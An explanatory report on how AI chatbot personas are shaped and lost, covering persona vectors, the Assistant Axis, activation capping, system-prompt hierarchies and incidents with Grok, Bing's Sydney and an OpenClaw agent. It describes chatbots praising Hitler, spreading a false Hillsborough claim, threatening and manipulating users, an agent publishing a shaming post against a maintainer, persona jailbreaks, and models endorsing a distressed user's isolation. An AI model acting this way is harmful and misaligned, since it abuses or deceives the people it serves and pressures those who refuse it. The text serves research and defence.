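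Steering a model with persona vectors works better for some traits than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. Empathy was natural in both models, so steering added little. Impoliteness, sarcasm and sycophancy were weak by default but steerable. A psychologist judged ten of the traits undesirable in a clinician, including premature reassurance and excessive intimacy. All ten were steerable, so a model that behaves well by default can apparently still be steered into behaving badly.

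The method did not work at all on a few traits. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, and found that two steerable traits could cancel each other out. Their scores are rough because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models being tested. They compared it with another judge on only three traits.

The prompt can also override the steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed a model's answers to a multiple-choice personality test, but it had no effect once the system prompt described a character. The model then answered in line with that description. This seriously limits steering on role-play platforms, where nearly every conversation starts with such a description.

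### A map of 275 characters

A character combines many traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that persona vectors together form a space, and that a persona is a stable region in it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such a space in three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model rated each reply as fully, partly or not at all in character. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for full and partial performances, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

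They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other.

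Lu and colleagues located the Assistant on this map by recording the models' activations while they answered as themselves, using the same questions. They scaled each direction from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles. The Assistant lay 0.03 from one end of the first direction, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. So the largest difference between characters inside these models is roughly how much each one resembles the Assistant.

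The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis with the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average for the fully played roles

The direction found by subtraction is similar to the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (1 would mean identical directions). Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction method for other models because the first component may not correspond to the Assistant in every model.

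Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself C-17 and wrote of praying to "the god of the code". Lu and colleagues also found that models move along the axis during some long or emotional conversations, and that limiting this movement reduces harmful replies.

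Much of the axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the mapping on the base version of Gemma and found a nearly identical structure. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. This was the only base model they mapped this way, and they used replies that the post-trained version had written. The match therefore shows that the base model represents these characters similarly when processing text, but not that it would portray them the same way in its own writing. A second test gives some evidence about what base models write. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often described supportive work, such as therapy and consulting.

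The map's components account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat replies, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the reply. The second and third components differ between models and are hard to interpret. The list of roles is probably incomplete, and some of what makes up the Assistant may not lie along a straight line or show up in the activations at all. None of the three models was a frontier system or used step-by-step reasoning in the tests, so the map may look different in the chatbots that most people use.

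A persona's distance from the Assistant also doesn't measure its cruelty. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the smaller Gemma 3 4B, found another way a model can behave strangely without becoming hostile. The internal state that the model uses for role-play sometimes switches on when a user expresses strong emotion, and the Assistant then becomes bizarre and theatrical even though nobody asked it to play a part.

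## Changing tone by instruction: system prompts, presets and persona files

A developer can change a chatbot's manner without retraining it by adding a few sentences of instructions that the model reads before it replies. The operator of a product built on the model can add more, and so can the user. These instructions often conflict, so developers train models to rank them.

### Who outranks whom

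OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. Its *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules apply in every conversation, and neither developers nor users can override them. System instructions come from OpenAI, developer instructions from whoever builds a product on the model, and user instructions from the person typing. Guidelines are OpenAI's defaults for things like style, and instructions from any other level can override them.

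The level of a default also determines how easily a conversation can override it. OpenAI says a model may adjust its tone to hints, such as the user's own slang, but should give up truthfulness only when explicitly instructed. The default against abusive language is weak by design, and a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. OpenAI is stricter about emotional dependence. In October 2025 it added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the chatbot, so on paper an operator can't instruct a companion chatbot to cut its user off from friends.

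The model learns this ranking in training. Every instruction reaches it as text in one long sequence, with markers that show the source, but nothing in this format forces the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind its written rules and can never cover every situation.

### Why a manner brings opinions with it

Under the persona selection model, an instruction about tone is also evidence about who is speaking. People who say they aren't afraid to offend tend to share opinions as well as a writing style, and a model trained on their writing has probably learned both. An instruction to be "blunt" is milder, but blunt people in human writing also judge more harshly and reassure less.

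An instruction to "match the user's tone" carries a different risk, because it lets the user control the chatbot's tone with each message. People express despair and suspicion partly through tone, so a reply that matches the tone of a despairing or suspicious user comes close to agreeing with them.

OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises programmers to define an agent's personality in the system prompt because this helps control "verbosity, structure, and decision-making style". Verbosity and structure are matters of form, but a change in decision-making style can change what the agent advises the user to do.

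### Grok's 16 hours in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X summon it by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that sits between X and the bot. According to the company, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally added outdated instructions to those Grok was already following. The outdated instructions described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for not caring who disapproves) and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media.

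Grok then answered a question about "anti-white hate" by recommending Adolf Hitler, and went on to approve of camps, Maginative reports. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game version of the dictator. On 9 July a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok over posts insulting President Erdogan and others, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

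xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. The company said that no other service running on Grok's models was affected. If so, the added instructions, or something else specific to the bot on X, must have set off the outburst.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether a fault disappears. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Only the first is openly about attitude. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and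 to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. CBS News quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI deleted the instructions, reran simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong, and rebuilt the system around the bot. It also added monitoring and published the new system prompt. The company said that it normally tests both new models and the bot's system prompt before release. The faulty update was in neither of them, which may be how it escaped those tests.

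The ablations are better evidence than anything Google or Tencent published about their chatbots' outbursts, but xAI gave no figures from them, and its account omits another possible cause. Shortly before the incident, xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and PolitiFact reports another not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects by timing. Ablation could separate them, but xAI did not say whether it had also tested the lines in the public prompt. According to The Decoder, the replacement prompt still told Grok to assume bias in the media and to trust its own "knowledge and values".

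Within days xAI had to edit the prompt again. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes inferred that it should agree with its maker and searched X for Musk's views, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes.

### Requests for "vulgar" posts in 2026

Users could blame a software update for Grok's abusive posts in July 2025, but in early March 2026 X users got such posts by asking for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes replies that attacked Islam and Hinduism in racist and profane language. When football fans asked for attacks on rival clubs, Grok wrote posts about fatal disasters, including the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, eight of them Manchester United players.

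When a user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool, Grok blamed the club's supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* notes that a 2016 inquest had cleared the fans. The user had asked for a vulgar tone, and Grok added a false claim that people who talk about Liverpool in that tone often make. Under OpenAI's scheme, a request for crude language would not by itself suspend truthfulness, but the Grok post shows how easily false claims can accompany crude language.

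Social Media Today connects the posts with Grok's "unhinged mode", though Harris mentions only ordinary requests for vulgar comments. Either way, the model did roughly what users had asked, so the incident is hard to describe as a malfunction, and X did not treat it entirely as one. X's head of global government affairs told British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating, Vibe 107.6 reports. X had deleted many of the posts by then, but LBC found no announced change to how Grok handles requests to be vulgar.

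A user who asks a chatbot to roast them has agreed to be insulted, but a public reply requested by one user also reaches people who never agreed to it, such as the bereaved families of Hillsborough. If a chatbot's instructions are ranked only by whether they come from the developer, operator or user, these people are protected only when one of the higher-ranked rules covers them.

### Personality settings in ChatGPT

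Most people who change a chatbot's tone do it from a menu. As of September 2026, ChatGPT offers its Default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025, users have also been able to adjust individual characteristics. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* recommended this to anyone who found the chatbot rude. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to more, less or default. Choosing less warmth should make replies emotionally neutral without making them shorter or less complete.

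A ChatGPT preset works alongside the user's custom instructions and saved memories. A saved preference for serious replies may tone down a playful preset, and so can instructions within a conversation. Presets are meant to affect how ChatGPT converses, not the things it makes, so a user with the Cynical preset should still get an ordinary cover letter. According to OpenAI, personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't change its capabilities or safety rules.

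OpenAI's own sample replies suggest that a preset can change the answer as well as the tone. In one example, a person whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Friendly and Candid replies are both that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is "Without more data you cannot conclude anything." In another, the question is whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. The Efficient reply is that it is possible but limited, and the Candid reply is not really. These differences are small and come from single examples written for a help page, but for an anxious person, "probably" and "you cannot conclude anything" are different advice.

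The Cynical preset is the closest ChatGPT comes to offering hostility on request. OpenAI describes it as sarcastic and irreverent but "not hostile", and in the sample replies it mostly mocks the situation rather than the user. For example, it tells a user who is anxious about an unanswered text that an hour's silence is no "secret referendum on your worth as a human". OpenAI has not published a test of how well the preset avoids hostility when the user is in real distress.

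A preset can also affect people who never chose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a preset called Nerdy. In the preset's system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as elsewhere. The prompt was only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also trained models to use the Nerdy style by rewarding replies that fitted it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favoured replies with creature words.

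OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own replies as examples. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but the mechanism isn't specific to them, and a reward for sarcasm could presumably spread in the same way.

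### The swearing reports of August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began to report profanity they had not asked for. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, a journalist describes writing "God damn" in a casual chat about a television series, after which ChatGPT used a stronger word to condemn a character. The journalist's colleagues had noticed similar language, as had users in two Reddit threads. The swearing in the journalist's chat was for emphasis and was not directed at the user, so the tone changed without becoming hostile.

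The journalist attributed the swearing to OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company had updated that week. Viltovsky's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* says the document makes avoiding profanity a guideline that context can implicitly override. That explains why ChatGPT is allowed to swear, but it is a poor explanation of why it started in August. The update came on 18 August, and on the same day the Jordanian news site Khaberni reported in *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية* (2026) that users had been noticing the swearing for two weeks. OpenAI's summary of the update doesn't mention profanity either.

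Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* (2026) notes that the swearing coincided with the move of free users to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Several users thought ChatGPT was copying their style, though one insisted they had never sworn at it.

OpenAI can also change the default tone through instructions that users never see. In January 2026 it edited the default personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context. The August swearing could have come from a similar edit or from a new model that follows informal cues more readily. People outside OpenAI would need to compare the same conversations across models and prompts to tell which.

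In a November study by the testing company Vals, the models swore in their working notes when a task was going badly. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) stresses that this language was not in the output sent to users. One model used a single swear word 316 times, 241 of them in two runs that had gone out of control.

### An agent with a "soul" file

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and many get their persona from a text file. OpenClaw, a program for running such agents, uses a file called SOUL.md. The agent reads it at the start of each session and may also edit it, so the persona can change without the agent's owner being involved.

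In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. In response, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology.

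The agent's anonymous operator came forward a few days later and shared the persona file, which AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces along with Shambaugh's analysis. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also includes restraints, such as "Charm over cruelty" and a crudely worded instruction not to be obnoxious. It contains no request to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

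The operator said their supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials around it suggest that a "not" is missing.) After the criticism began, the operator's only advice was that the agent "should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

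Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for the first explanation is 59 hours of unbroken activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator can't be verified, may have invented the file, and had chances to intervene. Shambaugh also can't tell who wrote the file's combative lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added, and the agent might have added it after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

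Even if the file is genuine, outsiders can only infer that it influenced the post. The operator switched between models from several companies, and outsiders have no logs of the agent's private work. Someone could test the file's influence by replaying the rejection many times with the original file, with OpenClaw's standard one, and with single lines removed, as xAI did for Grok. Without such a test, the file and the standing instruction to respond without asking anyone are both plausible causes.

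### When the persona text goes missing

A persona can also fail because the model never receives it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied an agent called Paul that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One day in February, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else, and said it could not message its user on the chat service they were using.

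The failure came from the software around the model, which sent the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history was intact, so the model could still read everything it had written as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the persona was weakened by an accumulation of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompted the agent at intervals to check for work. But when he replayed the conversation with the persona in the system prompt, he saw no failure in 46 attempts.

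He then ran 60 sessions with between 1 and 15 heartbeats before a human message. None of the 20 sessions failed when the persona was re-sent every turn, but 37 of 40 failed without it, and one heartbeat did about as much damage as 15. The conversation history was sometimes enough to maintain the persona without the prompt. In 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a human replaced the heartbeats just before the prompt was left out, the model never treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the prompt brought the persona back every time he tried, including in five sessions where he had left it out earlier in the conversation.

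Arguing with the agent worked less well. Telling it that it was plainly in the conversation restored normal behaviour in only 13 of 37 cases, and even then the recovery could be superficial. In a further test, Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents whom he was talking to. Only one still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their prompt.

The study covers one persona, Paul, on one model, but another OpenClaw user reported the same fault three months later. The program now re-sends the persona on every turn by default. Such a fault could hurt someone attached to a companion even without hostile words. One of the agents dismissed the user's attempt to reach it as "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me". In nine of the 37 failures, the user would have received nothing, because the delivery software would have discarded the reply as a routine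 heartbeat.

### What instructions control reliably

Instructions most reliably control a persona's name and visible features such as length, formatting and formality, as long as the software includes the instructions at every turn. An operator can check these features in any reply, and they rarely conflict with anything else the model has learned. However, even an instruction included at every turn can have less effect over a long conversation.

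An instruction can also suppress a habit without removing it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so the company added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to stop it. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line for users who want the goblins back. If the habit were contempt for the user, every product built on the model would need such a line, and the contempt could return wherever someone removed the line by accident.

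Conflicts between instructions are less predictable. Fraile Navarro cites 2026 work in which models did not reliably follow the ranking of instructions when some kinds of constraint clashed. A general rule such as "be kind" is a weak counter to several vivid lines about never backing down, because those lines describe how to act in an argument, while the model must infer what kindness requires there.

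Instructions are least reliable when they are meant to change a chatbot's tone without changing its judgement. An operator who wants a blunter chatbot therefore has to test both. This means sending it messages from angry, grieving and deluded users as well as routine questions, and comparing the advice and factual claims in its replies with those from before the change.

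## Loss of character in long and emotional conversations

The agent called Paul lost its persona because of a software fault. A chatbot can also slip out of character with all its instructions in place, because of the subject or length of a conversation. The first widely reported case was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

### Sydney

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was one of the early testers. According to the agency's report in the Arizona Daily Star, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied having made them and grew more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence linking him to a 1990s murder, and mocked his face, teeth and posture. WFAE (2023) reports that the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft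 should shut down the chatbot.

The chatbot was hostile to O'Brien, but its messages to Kevin Roose of the New York Times were closer to manipulation. It told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) quotes it as telling him, "You're married, but you're not satisfied." WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) describes how Roose asked for help with buying a rake and got a sensible list of things to consider, followed by more pleas for his love.

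An earlier version may have behaved the same way in India. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with another robot, and replied "You are alone and powerless" to a threat to report it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020.

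About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. Reflecting the user's tone is a plausible cause when users were trying to provoke the chatbot, but it doesn't obviously explain declarations of love to a man asking about rakes. Microsoft did not mention that the chatbot itself had become a topic in all three conversations.

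On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation. Microsoft justified the limit with its own data, in which most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. According to *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023), it raised the limits four days later to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft then added a counter of remaining turns and a setting for reply style.

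Bing also began declining to continue the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft introduced these refusals at about the same time as the turn limits, so outsiders couldn't tell which helped more. The limits would help if long sessions were the problem, but not if certain subjects were, since a user could still raise those in the first message.

### Which conversations move a model away from the Assistant

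In January 2026 Lu and colleagues published experiments that help separate the effect of a conversation's subject from the effect of its length. They used the Assistant Axis to track how close Gemma, Qwen and Llama stayed to their default persona throughout conversations with another model playing the user. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each of these four kinds, the researchers wrote five fictional users and had a model produce 20 topics per user, which gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. The models under test had no system prompt.

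In all three models, coding and writing conversations stayed within the Assistant's normal range, while therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved well away from it. This happened whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so it is unlikely to come from one simulated user's habits.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages that came before the most and least Assistant-like replies. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models close to the Assistant. Four kinds of message moved them away:

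- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings ("You're still hedging")
- demanding a description of its inner experience
- asking for prose in a particular author's voice
- confiding something painful, such as hands that shook throughout a pottery class.

The pattern fits Sydney quite well. O'Brien's question about pulling the plug was about the chatbot itself, and the practical request about a rake briefly brought back an ordinary search assistant. Nobody has measured Bing's activations in those conversations, so this is only a resemblance.

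### Whether "drift" is the right word

The user's latest message predicts a model's position on the axis fairly well, although the word "drift" suggests that the model moves a little further from its starting point with every turn. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used each message alone to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis and how much the position would change from the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

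Suppose a model's position is 8 after a practical message and 2 after an emotional one, whatever came before. In a conversation with one practical message, two emotional ones and another practical one, its positions would be 8, 2, 2 and 8. The type of message predicts the position perfectly but predicts the change poorly, since the first emotional message lowers the position by 6 and the second doesn't change it. If the model instead drifted, with each emotional message lowering its position by 2 from wherever it was, the type of message would predict the change well and the position poorly. The actual measurements look much more like the first case.

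So "drift" describes the conversation better than the model. Over 15 turns, a simulated user confides more and more, or presses harder on the question of consciousness, and the model's position shifts in response. However, a message in the tenth turn reflects the nine turns before it, so its effect can't be fully separated from theirs. An R² of 0.53 also leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and some of that could be an effect that builds up over the conversation. A cleaner test would put the same message after short and long conversations and compare the replies.

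A conversation can also bring a model back to its Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it readily gave unethical advice. As the user asked for ordinary explanations of how to research investments, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

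Lu and colleagues found that models answered harmful requests more often when an earlier reply was further from the Assistant. They combined 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges at different distances from the Assistant. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The correlations between the opening reply's distance and how often the model answered the harmful request ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the models.

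Correlations of that size are moderate, with distance accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model has moved towards. Replies near the Assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers, so closeness to the Assistant is a better sign of safety than distance is of danger. The experiment is also limited as evidence about emotional harm, because the researchers moved the models by assigning roles rather than through long conversations, and counted answers to dangerous requests rather than insults or manipulation.

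### Activation capping

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time would change every reply, including those that needed no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far away. At each token, the software replaces the activations h with:

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, h·v measures how far the activations lie along it, and τ is the lowest value the cap allows. Suppose v has length 1, h·v is 2 and τ is 5. The difference h·v − τ is −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v is the same as adding 3v, which raises the position along the axis from 2 to 5 and leaves every other direction unchanged. If h·v were 7, the difference would be 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and the activations would not change.

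The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 earlier replies. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each model.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which, from those starting rates, would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of the jailbreaks working.

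Capping barely lowered the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved them. The emotional intelligence test was useful because holding a model close to a professional persona might have made it colder. However, Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and used the same tests to choose the one they reported, so the method may do somewhat worse on new material.

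### What capping changed for distressed users

In one case study, a simulated user told Llama about a growing attachment to it. Llama was cautious at first, but later claimed that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before". Its position on the axis fell slowly during the conversation. When the user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and wrote about leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency. Similarly, after a user confided a traumatic experience, Qwen promised to be with the user forever, encouraged a plan to go off-grid and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

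These replies were warm rather than hostile, and they combined harmful agreement with the kind of attachment that companion apps encourage. A tone filter, or a persona vector for impoliteness, would probably have missed them.

The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping. Llama still engaged with the user, but it suggested contacting other people and treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Qwen also gave support while pointing the user towards others. The replay fairly compares replies to the same words, but a real user would have reacted to the better replies, and the conversation would have gone differently. Lu and colleagues don't present the capped replies as the best way to respond to someone in danger.

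The evidence for capping comes from only two open-weight models and from simulated users. Human inspectors checked that the conversations sounded natural, but a study with real people might find different patterns. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which developers such as OpenAI and Google have but companies that build companion apps on somebody else's model usually don't. Lu and colleagues leave running it in a commercial service as an open problem.

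### Newer models in long coding sessions

Studies of commercial frontier models have to rely on the models' replies. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions from 29 volunteers who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. When asked one of these questions, "What's your favorite programming language?", a model tends to disclaim any preference in a fresh chat, but after a long session it may answer "Python" and give reasons.

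A judge model scored each reply from 0 (out of the usual assistant manner) to 3 (fully in it). The researchers also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, and called the difference between the two scores persona drift. They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 of them had a drift of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models that they tested at 12 points in the session, average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither a model's maker nor its ability to reason step by step predicted its drift.

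This design comes close to the cleaner test of drift because it asks the same question after conversations of different lengths. The gap was usually there at the first measurement and didn't grow as the session went on. It also didn't shrink when the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary to save space, with an average change of only 0.03 points across 169 summaries. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one. These results suggest that the model responds quickly to the kind of text in front of it rather than slowly losing character.

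The gap may be compatible with the finding of Lu and colleagues that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant, because the two groups measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues judged how it answered a personal question afterwards. The comparison across 23 models is also flawed because every model read a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the gap may be imitation of Claude.

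The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test on all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, their main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judge models from different companies disagreed on whether the gap was positive or negative. They agreed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A later round in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost none for GPT-6, and an intermediate gap for Claude Fable 5.1, so progress in general ability has evidently not removed the effect. But naming a favourite language is harmless, and the study did not measure whether models with a large gap also treat users worse.

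Ding and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no access to the model's activations, inserting a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. The exchange included the reminder "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and an example of a correctly formatted answer. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly every model, partly because the model had been told to disclaim the preferences that the judge was looking for. On other formatting tasks, however, a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention persona worked just as well. The exchange therefore seems to act as a general reset, and the question about the rake may have had the same effect on Sydney for one reply.

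### When to remind a model of its persona

When an operator gives a chatbot a persona, the model may lose it over a long conversation and return to its default manner. One proposed reason is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so the model may give it less weight. A 300-token prompt is 30% of a 1,000-token conversation but 1% of a 30,000-token one.

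*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reminding a model of its persona. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn of each 28-turn conversation. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each kind of reminder and 200 with none. They sent some reminders on a fixed schedule and others only when the rating had moved too far from its starting value.

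| Reminder | Average rating at start | Average rating at end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

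Without reminders, the student's symptoms had almost disappeared by the end. Every kind of reminder slowed the decline but did not stop it. Sending reminders when drift was detected was not clearly better than sending them on a fixed schedule, perhaps because drift can be detected only after the persona has weakened. The triggered reminders also saved no effort, since they were sent at least as often as the scheduled ones.

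The content of the reminder mattered more. In the most successful version, a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target and wrote instructions about what was missing. Its advantage may be overstated, because the second model was given the ratings for each symptom and the judges rated the same symptoms.

Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after a single reply. Under the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about five points over the stretches without a reminder and hardly changed over those with one. This agrees with Fraile Navarro's experience that Paul's persona never failed when the software sent it on every turn. For an operator, sending the persona every time takes less work than building a monitor. But a fictional student with ADHD is very different from the default Assistant, and nobody has shown that the same reminders would stop the Assistant from becoming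 too intimate with a distressed user.

### When two models talk to each other

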